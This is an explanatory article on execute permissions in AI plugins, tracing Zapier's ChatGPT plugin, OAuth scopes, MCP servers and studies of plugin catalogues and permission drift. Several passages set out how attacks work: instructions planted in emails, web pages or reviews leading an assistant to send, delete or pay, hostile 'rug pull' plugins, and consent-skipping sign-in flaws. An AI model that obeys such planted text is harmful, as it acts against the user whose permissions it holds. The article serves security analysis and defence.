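# Execute-action permissions in AI plugins and the risk of malicious automation

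## How a plugin gets permission to act

An AI plugin is a package that lets an AI model use an outside service, such as a mail account, a calendar or a customer database. Vendors also call plugins apps, connectors or GPT actions. Some plugins only fetch information, while others can send mail, edit records, delete files or start workflows. Plugins that take such actions need an execute permission, which lets them run operations as well as read data.

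Execute permissions make an assistant useful, but they also create a risk of malicious automation, in which a task or recurring workflow runs under a user's permission but serves an attacker. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into a server, because the user has already granted the permission. Malicious automation damages the integrity of the connected system, the security property that data and settings change only when authorised parties change them in authorised ways. If someone quietly alters a supplier's bank details in an accounts table, the table has lost its integrity, even if no outsider has read it.

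### The parts of a plugin

The host is the application that runs the model and forwards its requests, such as ChatGPT or a coding assistant. The plugin server is the program that receives a request and carries it out on the connected service. An action (called a "tool" in technical documents) is an operation that a plugin offers the model, such as "send email" or "find a contact".

Zapier, whose platform links thousands of web apps, ran a ChatGPT plugin until April 2024 that is a simple example of these parts. Its whole design fits in one short file, the manifest, which describes what the plugin does and how a host connects to it. The manifest contains a description written for the model, the addresses for signing in and for fetching the list of actions, and the single permission string that the host must request, `nla:exposed_actions:execute`. According to the description, the model can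 use any of "20k+ app actions the user has chosen to expose".

That string is a scope, a named permission attached to an access token. A service issues the token once the user has consented, and whoever presents it gets the permissions it carries. "NLA" stands for Natural Language Actions, Zapier's name for the interface; "exposed actions" are the things the permission applies to; and "execute" is what the holder may do with them. Zapier's *Authentication*, developer documentation for the interface that came next, describes the scope as "Run AI Actions".

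The manifest requests no narrower scope, such as read-only access or access to one app at a time. Many services divide permissions more finely. For example, OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) mentions read access to files or to a calendar as the kind of scope a user sees on a consent screen.

### From setup to result

A user or developer first exposes an action, which means making it available to the model. Zapier's March 2023 documentation, preserved as APIs.guru's *Zapier Natural Language Actions (NLA) API* (2023), describes a small pop-up window where users do this. The user picks an action, such as "Slack: Send Channel Message", signs in to Slack, and either gives each field a fixed value or leaves it on the default, "Have AI guess". Sending a Slack message takes two fields, the channel and the text, so a user who changes nothing lets a language model choose both.

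Slack checks the user's identity at this point and gives Zapier a credential, which Zapier keeps. The finished arrangement has two grants, one from Slack to Zapier and one from Zapier to ChatGPT. ChatGPT never holds a credential that Slack would accept.

The grant to ChatGPT runs through OAuth, the common standard that lets a user authorise one service to act in another without handing over a password. ChatGPT starts the process when the user first sends a message that needs the plugin: a sign-in button appears, as OpenAI's *GPT Action authentication* describes for the later GPT actions. The exchange then goes like this:

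1. The host sends the user's browser to Zapier's authorisation page, together with the host's own ID, a return address and the scope it wants.
2. The user signs in to Zapier and approves the request or refuses it.
3. If the user approves, Zapier sends the browser back to the return address with a short code.
4. The host sends that code to Zapier along with a secret that identifies the host, and gets back an access token and a refresh token, which it can later trade for a new access token when the old one expires.

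The user sees the permission spelled out only at the second step. In the AI Actions product that replaced the original interface, the user agrees that the app may view and run the actions the user enables for it and view their results, according to Zapier's *Create AI actions within an AI app*. Zapier checks who the user is and which registered host sent the request. It also collects some basic information from developers before letting them use OAuth with its customers, but says that it cannot guarantee any of these apps and that customers must judge whether a developer is trustworthy. Nobody reviews a particular action during consent, since the model has not proposed one yet.

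A user can choose which actions to expose before or after consenting to the connection. A later Zapier help page puts consent first. These are separate decisions, and the user can expose another action weeks after approving the connection. No second consent screen appears, because the approved scope already covers the new action.

The host now stores the tokens and attaches the access token to every request it makes for that user. OpenAI says it encrypts stored tokens, creates short-lived access tokens from the refresh token as needed and discards them almost at once. It also keeps credentials out of the text that the model reads. This protects against text that an attacker plants to get the model to reveal a token. It does much less against planted text that gets the model to use the plugin, because the host automatically attaches the token to the resulting request.

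Tokens and keys need this care because anyone who holds one can use it. Developers can use an API key in place of OAuth, and Zapier warns that if a user has a "Gmail: Find email" action, anyone who obtains that user's key can read all of their mail. Zapier also advises treating the long-lived connection tokens in its current product like passwords.

The host then fetches the user's list of exposed actions, each with an ID and a brief summary, from the address in the manifest. The model uses those summaries and the conversation so far to decide whether to act and which action to use. Its call needs only one parameter, `instructions`, which contains a sentence or so of ordinary language. On Zapier's side, a second language model turns that text into exact field values, including Slack's internal ID for a channel.

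Three parties can therefore fill the same field, and the 2023 documentation on APIs.guru gives their order of priority. A value the user fixed during setup comes first, then a value that the host's model or the developer supplies for that field (a "hint"), and last the guess that Zapier's model makes from the instructions. In Zapier's example of a sensitive Slack message, the user fixes the channel to "#testing" and lets the AI write only the text. The channel is then the only user choice that is still binding at this stage, and the two models make the other choices. Spreadsheet actions leave the most undecided, because if the user lets the AI pick the sheet, even the column names are unknown until the action runs.

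When the plugin server receives the call, it checks that the token is valid and that the user has enabled the action for this host. It then sends its own request to Slack, using the Slack credential from setup, and Slack applies whatever limits it places on that account. For example, Zapier says of its current product that an employee who cannot change anyone's employment status in the personnel system Rippling cannot do so through Zapier either.

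The server receives a token, an action ID and some instructions. The request does not show whether the instructions came from the user or from a web page that the model read.

Finally, the server reports success, an error, an empty result or a preview to the model, along with a version of the data that Zapier has trimmed to about 500 words. The trimming drops machine data such as IDs and headers and favours plain text, so that a developer can insert the result straight into the model's context. In the documentation's example, a search for an email returns the sender, subject and body. The model thus reads text written by someone outside the conversation, and can then choose another action with that text in its context. The user can check the model's actions in a log, which Zapier's *Manage your AI actions* describes as a page listing every run with its status, date, action and app.

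### Previewing an action

A plugin can require a person's approval after the model chooses an action and before the server runs it. Zapier built this step into the call as an optional parameter named `preview_only`. When the caller sets it to true, the server works out all the field values but does not run the action. It returns the values with a link that lets a person run the action from a browser. Packt's *Zapier's AI features* shows an example from the 2023 plugin, in which ChatGPT offered a link to review and confirm a drafted email, and the linked page had one button to edit the draft and another to run the action.

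In Zapier's later specification for AI Actions, the preview parameter defaults to false when running an action, so a call that omits it runs the action for real. The specification also lets a developer fix or ignore every field in advance so that the AI doesn't have to guess any values, and such a call cannot be a preview. This makes some sense because the preview exists to show what the AI guessed, though a person might still want to see a payment or a deletion before it happens, even if the AI guessed nothing.

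Zapier gives the user a checkbox for each action that requires a preview before the action runs, and it is ticked by default in most AI apps. In GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build, it is off unless the user ticks it. A developer can also make previews compulsory for an app, which removes the checkbox.

The host may also have its own approval step. Wojciech (2025), in *Zapier AI Actions in ChatGPT*, a post on Zapier's user forum, complained that ChatGPT still asked for confirmation of every action even though the preview box was unchecked. This is only one user's report, but it fits the design, because Zapier controls the checkbox and turning it off doesn't turn off ChatGPT's confirmation. Approval settings, and what they cover, vary a good deal among current hosts.

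### What one scope covers

Two users can give the plugin different permissions even when their tokens carry the same scope. One might expose only an action that finds documents, while the other exposes actions that send mail from a company account, update a sales database and post to a public channel. Inspecting the tokens alone would not show which grant is dangerous. What the plugin can do depends on the exposed actions, any values the user fixed, and the rights of the accounts behind them.

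Zapier's AI Actions specification separates "write" actions, which have side effects such as sending an email or updating a spreadsheet, from "search" actions, which return results. Developers can filter the catalogue by these types, but the OAuth scope doesn't distinguish between them. Zapier could have used separate scopes for searching and writing, and the consent screen would then have shown users the difference. Instead, users have to distinguish the actions one by one in the setup window.

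This arrangement is fairly restrictive if the user exposes few actions and sets fixed values for the important fields. It is arguably tighter than a mail provider's broad "read and write mail" scope. Its weakness is that the list of actions can change without the user consenting again. Users can switch actions on and off or revoke the whole connection, but they have to remember to do it.

The list also stopped being the only way to run an action. Zapier's *Stored Vs. Stateless Actions* distinguishes stored actions, which a user or developer configures ahead of time, from stateless actions, for which the developer's program supplies all the details when the action runs. Stateless actions give developers more control but leave users with no entry to review beforehand.

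### Single actions and recurring workflows

Besides running single actions on request, the plugin has a second function in its manifest, helping to set up Zaps. Zapier defines a Zap as an automated workflow made of a trigger and one or more actions. Once a user turns it on, it runs those actions every time the trigger event occurs. For example, a Zap might create a contact for each new sales lead.

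A single action runs once, so if it was a mistake, there is only one mistake to find. A Zap, by contrast, is saved and belongs to the user's account, according to Zapier's *How to run an action*, so it keeps working after the conversation that created it ends. If a forwarding Zap has the wrong address, it sends every later message there too. Recurring actions are far more useful to an attacker, since brief influence over the model can create a Zap that keeps running.

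The 2023 plugin had both, and its manifest contains instructions for the model to teach users about Zaps and encourage them to set up and enable some. The user still had a role. In Zapier's ordinary editor, a person builds a Zap, tests each step and publishes it, which gives them a natural chance to notice an unwanted step. According to Zapier, the Zap processes only data that arrives after publication.

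Models have since taken on more of this work. Zapier's *How tools work*, last modified on 1 December 2026, describes beta workflow tools that let an AI agent build and run a new type of Zap. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes triggers that start a task when a new Gmail message or Slack channel message arrives, or when there is activity on a GitHub pull request. A message from a stranger can therefore start a task, although the task can use only the access its connected account already has and pauses if an action requires approval.

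### From the 2023 plugins to the packages of 2026

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced on 23 March 2023 that ChatGPT could use third-party services through plugins. A week earlier, Tessalone (2023), in *(NLA) Natural Language Actions with AI API by Zapier*, had introduced the interface behind Zapier's plugin on the company's forum; by that November Zapier was replacing it with AI Actions. OpenAI closed the plugin beta in spring 2024. Zapier (2024) told users that existing plugin conversations would stop working on 9 April and pointed them to GPTs, whose creators could attach actions. GPT actions kept much of the plugin design, including a schema that lists the operations and a choice of sign-in methods such as OAuth. Next came apps built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which hosts and plugin servers exchange lists of actions and calls. OpenAI's *Configuring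 actions in GPTs* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for GPTs and directs creators to plugins, though their custom actions do not transfer automatically. As of 2026, "plugin" has a wider meaning than it did in 2023 and refers to a bundle that can hold apps, MCP servers, skills (written instructions for a workflow) and hooks (scripts that run at set moments, such as before or after an action).

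These packages grant no access themselves. OpenAI says that when a plugin bundles an app or an MCP server that needs authentication, access depends on the authorisation of that app or server, what the user may already do there and the workspace's rules. A plugin that contains only skills may connect to nothing. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* states that installing a plugin can start a sign-in but "cannot bypass provider or workspace permissions". What a plugin may do therefore now depends on the apps inside it, most of which still get their tokens through the OAuth path described above. Some instead use a connection that an administrator set up for everyone.

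Hooks are code that runs without the model deciding anything, so OpenAI advises organisations to check which commands a plugin's hooks and MCP servers start, and which credentials and network addresses they need.

Zapier MCP, the successor to Zapier's plugin, connects hosts to more than 10,000 apps. A ChatGPT user can add it as a plugin and sign in through OAuth. Zapier's *auth.md* lists no execute scope for it, only scopes for the user's identity, basic profile and email address, so the token's scopes no longer indicate that its holder can run actions.

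Control of the list of exposed actions has also shifted from the user to Zapier and the agent. By default, a new server runs in what Zapier calls agentic mode. Zapier automatically enables actions for apps the user has already connected to their account, and the agent then searches the catalogue and enables more by itself. According to Zapier, if a request needs an action that is not yet on the list, the agent finds and enables it as part of the same request. The user is prompted only for an app they have never connected. The 2023 manifest referred to actions "the user has chosen to expose", but in agentic mode the user's choice is mostly the earlier one of connecting an app to Zapier, perhaps years ago and for an unrelated workflow.

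Users who want the earlier arrangement can use managed mode, where they pick each action on Zapier's website and can lock field values, and the agent cannot add to the list. Account-wide restrictions on apps and actions apply in both modes. Unlike the 2023 scope, agentic mode has separate tools for running read actions and write actions, according to an earlier 2026 edition of Zapier's documentation, which lets a host tell them apart. Whether anyone is asked before the write tool runs depends on the host.

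## Why a valid permission can carry out an attacker's task

A service can check a plugin's token and scope, but not who came up with the action or why. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for using such tokens, defines three error codes, which cover malformed requests, expired or otherwise invalid tokens, and tokens whose scope is too narrow, but not requests the user never wanted.

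The software between the model and the service doesn't necessarily close this gap. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes capability gating, which determines which actions the model can use, from per-call authorisation, which determines whether a particular call may go ahead with the values it contains. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build AI agents, and of a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three gate capabilities by default, but none authorises the values in each call. A format check can reject an account number of the wrong type, but it can't detect that a well-formed number belongs to an attacker. In a test with a mock payment service, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prewritten call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and the change went through.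 The prewritten call tested the software around the model, so the result doesn't show how often a model would produce such a call.

### The confused deputy

This problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (1988), by Norm Hardy, gave it its name. Hardy's example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. It was used at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about language features in its own file in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory.

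Tymshare's billing file was also in the SYSX directory. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Every check worked as designed. Hardy traces the failure to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission for SYSX, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. He also explains why the obvious repairs fail. Barring the compiler from writing to other directories would block users who have good reasons to send output there. Blocking the billing file by name would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. Tymshare eventually let programs choose between their two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

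A model with a plugin is in much the same position as the compiler. The user's token supplies the authority, and a web page or an email can supply the target of the action, as the file name did for the compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays. The service can identify the program that called it but has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

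In Hardy's case, the Tymshare user who named the billing file was the person running the compiler. With a plugin, the user is usually honest, and the attacker puts instructions in content the model reads. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes the ambiguity as being about what the user intended, whereas in the traditional confused deputy problem it is about whom the deputy is serving.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that should hold only data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model has no such separation because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and argues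 that developers can reduce the risk but may never eliminate it.

Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and the user would give the compiler another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not have the compiler write the debugging output there.

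Zapier's fixed values work a little like this. A user who fixes the Slack channel during setup chooses the target and permits it in the same step, so text that the model reads later can't send the message elsewhere. Surapani and colleagues think that strict use of capabilities would rule out the confused deputy by design, but they found no agent framework that enforces it from end to end. They add that a capability for a whole email interface still permits too much. Hardy's remedy can work even if David C is right about models, because it limits what the model can reach and doesn't depend on its judgement. But it makes the assistant less useful, because the user must name the targets in advance.

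*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for an agent that uses its own higher permissions to serve a user who lacks them, such as an employee who asks for everyone's salary. Most attacks through plugins wouldn't count under that definition, because the user holds the permission that the attacker exploits. The wider meaning, which David C and Surapani et al. use, fits plugins better.

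### Four routes to malicious automation

An attacker can steal or forge a token, plant instructions in something the model reads, control a plugin, or trick the user. These routes need to be considered separately because a defence against one can leave the others open. Encrypting tokens, for example, does not stop the model from following planted instructions.

An attacker with a stolen token doesn't need the model. The token works until it expires or the user revokes it, although with a scope like Zapier's the user must also have exposed an action worth running. Forging a token is harder and generally requires the issuer's signing key or a server that checks tokens badly. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, connects recent incidents at major cloud providers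 to stolen, altered or forged tokens. Those incidents involved company sign-on systems, so they are evidence that attackers use such tokens, but not that they often use them against AI plugins.

An attacker can also get a fresh token through a flaw in the sign-in process. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how this can happen when a plugin server uses one fixed ID to represent all its clients to another service. The user approves the connection once, and the service records this in a browser cookie. Later the attacker sends the user a link that starts a new sign-in for the attacker's own client. If the user clicks it, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker gains access to the user's account.

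In prompt injection, a model reads text that an attacker has planted and follows it as if it came from the user. The text could be in an email, a web page, a support ticket or a shared document, and the attacker needs no credential and no code on the user's machine. The attack works only if the model reads and follows the text, the user has exposed an action that does what the attacker wants, and no approval step or other control stops the call. *Silent Egress* notes that the attacker doesn't need to know the technical format of the call, because the model formats it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but that they cannot reliably tell where those instructions came from. Models differ a good deal in how often they follow planted instructions.

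Once a user has installed a hostile plugin and, usually, authorised it, its operator can misuse any credentials the user has given it without waiting for the model to call an action. The operator can also put instructions in the plugin's action descriptions or results to get the model to use a different plugin. The plugin may have been harmless when the user approved it. Developers often run plugin servers themselves, so they can change a plugin's behaviour without the user installing anything new. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a list of 38 threats to systems built on MCP, includes this as a "rug pull". A hacker who breaks into an honest developer's server can make the same changes. Some plugin servers run on the user's own computer, where a hostile one may have direct access to files without a token.

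The attacker can also trick the user into authorising or launching something. They might give a plugin the name of a well-known service, or share a ready-made workflow with their own address in one of the fields. Model Context Protocol's guidance warns of local server setup instructions that contain a malicious startup command. The attack needs only one careless approval, which the logs will record as the user's consent. An approval step is a weak defence here because the attack works by getting the user to approve. Surapani and colleagues also warn that too many confirmations lead people to approve mechanically.

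A model can also cause similar damage with no attacker involved. Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete duplicate contacts, and it chooses the wrong list. The call carries the same token and uses the same action as it would in an attack, though this isn't malicious automation. The damage requires only a bad choice by the model and a destructive action available to it, meaning one that deletes, overwrites, sends, pays or runs commands in a way that is hard to undo.

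Mellafe Zuvic argues that a check on the call itself doesn't depend on why the model made the call. This is true of attacks, since a list of approved payout accounts blocks an attacker's account whether the call came from a planted email or a backdoor in the model. It is only partly true of mistakes, because the same list would let the model pay the wrong supplier if that supplier were on it.

### Risks in real plugins

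Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, examined how someone could misuse the plugins in OpenAI's store. They collected attacks from earlier research on the web, phones and connected devices that could also apply to plugins. They looked for new attacks using attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the possible ways of reaching it. They grouped the attacks by the parties involved (plugins and users, plugins and the AI platform, or plugins and other plugins) and by the attacker's goal.

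The researchers tested this taxonomy mainly on the 268 plugins in the store on 6 June 2023. They downloaded the manifests and API specifications and noted what each plugin did, whether it needed a linked account and what data it collected. If a plugin looked capable of an attack, they installed it in ChatGPT and tried the relevant function. They revised the taxonomy whenever they found a new possible attack or found that an attack was not feasible.

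Researchers found 27 plugins with the potential to hijack a user's account on another service, 35 that could harvest user data and 37 that could manipulate users. Twelve could intercept requests meant for another plugin, and six could take over the ChatGPT session. These figures shouldn't be added together because one plugin may be counted more than once.

The clearest case of excessive permission was two plugins for managing remote servers. ChatSSHPlug asked users to share a password or private key, and AutoInfra1 asked them to add its own key to the server's authorised keys. Either plugin's operator could then have logged in and taken over the machine. An OAuth scope limited to particular actions would have granted much less access.

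Having this power is not evidence that a developer meant to abuse it, since a plugin can't manage a server without access to it. Iqbal and colleagues say the risks they found may come from bugs, poor security practices, badly defined interfaces or the limits of the platform. They also found two copies of a plugin called Upskillr with the same code but different hosts. The copy that appeared not to be the original didn't respond when they tried it, so they couldn't tell whether its developer had bad intentions.

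The counts could underestimate or overestimate how many plugins are malicious. A manifest and an API specification don't reveal everything a developer's server does with a request, so a hostile plugin could look ordinary. The researchers carried out no attacks. They considered submitting a malicious plugin to test OpenAI's review process but decided against it because it might harm users.

OpenAI thanked the researchers but concluded that the issues posed no security risk to its platform. The researchers replied that the issues put users and plugins at risk as well as the platform. I think the disagreement was partly about whose security counts, since a plugin can empty a user's account on another service while ChatGPT itself works normally.

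### How permissions combine

One plugin in the study, AMZPRO, helps people write product descriptions for Amazon. Its own description contained an instruction for ChatGPT to reply only in English. When the plugin was enabled but not in use, ChatGPT still answered in English to a user who wrote in another language. The effect was minor, but all the enabled plugins shared one conversation, so text from any of them could influence how the model used the others.

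In this example, a session has three plugins. A read-only web plugin fetches pages. A mail plugin searches, sends and deletes mail. A workflow plugin creates recurring workflows and returns only the user's own settings, so no outsider's text comes in through it. The example assumes the worst case, in which the model follows planted text and no approval step stops it.

| Plugins in the session | Where planted text can enter | Actions it can reach |
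| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | Web pages, incoming mail | Fetch pages; search, send and delete mail; create workflows |
| Web plugin removed | Incoming mail | Search, send and delete mail; create workflows |
| Mail plugin removed | Web pages | Fetch pages; create workflows |
| Workflow plugin removed | Web pages, incoming mail | Fetch pages; search, send and delete mail |

If the web plugin is removed, an attacker can still trigger every destructive action by sending the user an email. Removing the workflow plugin prevents the attacker from setting up recurring actions, but leaves the mail actions available.

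Removing the mail plugin may achieve less than the table suggests. If the user has connected a mail account to the workflow service, a new workflow can send mail through that connection. To prevent this, the user would also have to disconnect the account from the workflow service.

If both the web and mail plugins are removed, the workflow plugin can still create workflows, but planted text can't enter the session. Outside text brought in by any plugin can reach every exposed action in the session. Adding a read-only plugin can therefore increase the risk more than adding another plugin with write access. A reviewer who assessed each plugin separately would miss this and would probably approve the web plugin as harmless.

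The rule depends on the host putting everything into one context. Iqbal and colleagues suggest running each plugin in its own sandbox, with a defined way to pass information between them. This would limit what can pass between plugins, but a mail plugin that both reads and deletes messages could still be attacked through the mail it reads.

### Stealing data and destroying it

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", uses "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through a model: the model has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could control, and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft.

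Destructive action requires only one of those conditions, the attacker's content, as long as the model can also take a damaging action and no effective control blocks it. For example, a shop assistant might read public customer reviews and be able to delete public product listings. It has no private data and no way to send anything out, so it passes Willison's test, but a planted review could still get it to delete the listings. The attacker doesn't need a reply from the model and can see the result by visiting the shop.

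According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed data-theft attacks by closing the channel through which the data left. That fix does not protect the shop, because the damage there happens inside the connected system. An attack can also combine data theft with damage of this kind. Willison gives the example of an email with instructions for an assistant to forward password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them from the inbox.

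David C repeats a proposal from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that would address both. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions would drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to send or delete the user's mail, so a model that had just read a stranger's email couldn't either. Applied strictly, this would also stop an assistant from reading and answering customers' messages, which is one of the main reasons to give it a mail plugin.

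## What permissions deployed plugins hold

*Security study based on the Chatgpt plugin system* (Ren, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Queensland, sorted the scopes that ChatGPT plugins requested into six classes, including "execute action permissions". Ren warned that an attacker who obtained such a permission could run malicious automation tasks and compromise the system's integrity. The thesis went online in 2025, but its data come from the original plugin store, which closed in April 2024.

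### The original ChatGPT store

Ren collected the store's listings for 1,033 plugins. OpenAI required developers to keep each manifest at a fixed path on the plugin's own domain, where ChatGPT could find it. Ren took the address of each plugin's legal notice from the store, tried the fixed path on the same domain, and found 373 manifests. Ren then extracted the scopes from the manifests that used OAuth and grouped them by the textual similarity of their names.

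The table gives Ren's percentages. Ren printed no plugin counts for these classes, so the counts in the last column are an inference.

| Class of scope | Share of OAuth plugins | Implied plugins out of 71 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No scope stated | 47.9% | 34 |
| Identity and email | 15.491% | 11 |
| Global or broad access | 12.675% | 9 |
| Read-write | 9.858% | 7 |
| OpenAI platform | 8.459% | 6 |
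| Project and task management | 2.816% | 2 |
| Execute action | 1.408% | 1 |

The shares appear to be fractions of 71 plugins, since 1/71 is 1.408% and every other share is within about 0.01 percentage points of a multiple of 1/71. The counts add up to 70, which leaves one plugin unexplained. Ren's only example of an execute permission, `nla:exposed_actions`, also has a share of 1.408%, and its name is the scope from Zapier's manifest without the last part. The execute class therefore appears to contain only Zapier's plugin.

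Ren also misread the scope as letting plugins perform "public tasks or commands". An exposed action isn't open to the public, and running one still requires the user's token. Ren's warning is sensible, since a stolen token or planted text could start unwanted tasks, but Ren inferred the danger from the scope's name, tested no attack that used it, and gave no evidence that such attacks had happened or of how easy they would be.

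Plugins outside the execute class, which holds only 1.4% of these plugins, could also make changes. The read-write and project classes allow changes by definition, and the global class includes scopes named "all" and "baas-full-access". Together with the execute class, these three make up 19 of the 71 plugins, or more than a quarter. Even the identity class contains a scope for modifying playlists and another, `w_member_social`, that LinkedIn uses for posting on a member's behalf. About half of the plugins stated no scope. The OAuth standard lets a service apply its own default in that case, so their manifests don't show what they could do.

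A count of plugins also doesn't show how much each one can do. Zapier is one entry in the table, but it offered a choice of more than 20,000 app actions, probably more than all the other plugins in the sample combined.

The sample covers only about 7% of the store and excludes plugins whose manifests Ren couldn't read. Developers who hid their manifests may also have chosen their scopes more carefully, but nobody has checked.

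Ren also sent requests to the plugins' servers from outside ChatGPT to see which would answer. The thesis reports that 173 plugins returned valid data, but it gives the number of failures as 172 in one place, 173 in another, and 159 in a table where the failures listed by reason add up to 173. *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed paper on the same store, also reports 173 successes and 159 failures. Its figures are safer to use because its failures listed by reason do add up to 159.

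Of the 173 plugins that answered, 141 declared that they needed no authentication, so they were probably working as their developers intended. The other 32 are more worrying because 24 answered without the sign-in they were supposed to require, and eight answered when the researchers supplied a verification token from the plugin's own manifest.

OpenAI's security team acknowledged the findings but said fixing them was outside its scope. When the researchers repeated the test on the store's last day, 36.9% of the open plugins and 29.2% of the 24 with a faulty sign-in no longer answered outside requests.

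### The catalogues of 2026

ChatGPT's current directory is growing much faster than the old store did. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) used publication dates in OpenAI's records to count 122 apps in December 2025 and 888 by early May 2026, with 369 added in March.

The most detailed figures on what these plugins can do come from PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*. PromptArmor, a security company, tracked the plugins for ChatGPT and Anthropic's assistant Claude from mid-May to the end of June 2026. It sells monitoring of changes to these plugins, so it benefits if customers find the changes alarming. The count by Wang and colleagues independently supports the growth of the ChatGPT catalogue but does not corroborate PromptArmor's other figures.

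PromptArmor divided ChatGPT's actions into three groups, using OpenAI's labels for those that can delete or overwrite. The percentages below follow from its counts.

| ChatGPT actions | Start | End | Share at start | Share at end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only | 5,115 | 13,809 | 71.6% | 68.3% |
| Write, not destructive | 1,235 | 3,990 | 17.3% | 19.7% |
| Destructive | 798 | 2,415 | 11.2% | 11.9% |
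| All | 7,148 | 20,214 | 100% | 100% |

The number of destructive actions tripled, but their share barely changed because the whole catalogue almost tripled. The increase came mostly from developers publishing more of everything, rather than from a turn towards dangerous actions.

Users connect whole plugins, so the number of destructive actions in each plugin matters as well as their share. Between May and the end of June, the average ChatGPT plugin went from about 7 actions to more than 10, and from 0.8 destructive actions to 1.2, an increase of about 50%. Claude's catalogue changed less. It grew from 5,905 actions to 7,750, and the share that could write fell from 28.0% to 27.3%.

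Most of ChatGPT's new destructive actions seem to have come from new plugins. PromptArmor found that existing plugins added 196 destructive actions, compared with a total increase of 1,617. A user who connected no new plugins would have avoided most of the increase.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tries to estimate which actions people use, which a catalogue of available actions can't show. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 actions from public MCP servers and sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the model. The share of usage from actions that change something rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of the rise came from general-purpose actions, such as controlling a browser or a computer.

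"Usage" here means package downloads, which Stein had for 3,854 servers. A download doesn't show that anyone ran a particular action, and a server with twenty actions may get most of its downloads because of one. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads, so the trend may be weak evidence about mail or accounting plugins. Still, it suggests that what people do with plugins could have changed a lot even though the share of destructive actions in ChatGPT's catalogue stayed almost constant.

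### How permissions drift

A plugin's permissions can also change after a user or company has approved it. PromptArmor calls this drift and recorded at least one change in 931 of 2,517 plugins (37%). The two catalogues held only 1,442 plugins at the start, so many of the 2,517 must have joined partway through and had less time to change. The rate for plugins present throughout could well be higher.

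Existing plugins gained 1,686 actions and requested 86 new scopes. Twenty-one plugins that had been entirely read-only gained write actions, 16 of them in ChatGPT and 5 in Claude. These are under 1% of the plugins, but an earlier review would be most misleading for them, since the reviewer may have approved them precisely because they could only read. Another 12 individual actions changed from read-only to write-capable.

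Dropbox's plugin grew from 8 actions to 24. The number that could write rose from 3 to 10, the number labelled destructive from 0 to 4, and the number of scopes from 0 to 8. Slack's plugin went from 14 actions to 32, with new ones for deleting and editing messages, and Miro's plugin for Claude went from 1 write action to 15. These are well-known companies, and many customers presumably wanted the new features, but a customer who approved one of these plugins in May would have reviewed a different set of actions from the one it had by July.

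Other changes affected how the model uses a plugin. Developers rewrote 1,127 action descriptions, and 283 plugins began to add their own instructions to the model's context, mostly to help it use the plugin well, according to PromptArmor. Aleph's plugin, for example, instructed the model to call a feedback action whenever a result was wrong or incomplete. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could contain sensitive data from the user's work.

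The "every 9 minutes" in the title is an average across all the plugins, or roughly 6,700 changes in six weeks. The 18 busiest vendors that PromptArmor lists account for about 1,900 of them, including 310 from Datadog. Most plugins recorded no change.

Studies of the public MCP registry, where anyone can publish a plugin server, also find considerable change but disagree on how much. Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers that had more than one version. About 51% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, the meaning or destination had changed while the identifiers stayed the same, which Kraishan calls silent change. Bharti's 89-day study, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), found a much lower rate. Descriptions ever changed for only 8.6% of 19,099 servers, and the most active 5% accounted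 for 61% of all changes, according to the summary in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026).

The two results are closer than they look. Kraishan left out servers with only one version, which have no recorded changes. The 3,242 servers with rewritten descriptions are 36% of Kraishan's sample but 15% of the whole registry, and the changes were recorded over up to eleven months, compared with Bharti's three. Most servers seem to stay the same, while a minority change often.

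Neither study measures changes to the actions themselves, because the registry does not record them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined the actions directly and found that in the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original actions and removed another 22.1%. A modification could be anything from a corrected typo to a new ability to delete.

### Why nobody has to approve the change

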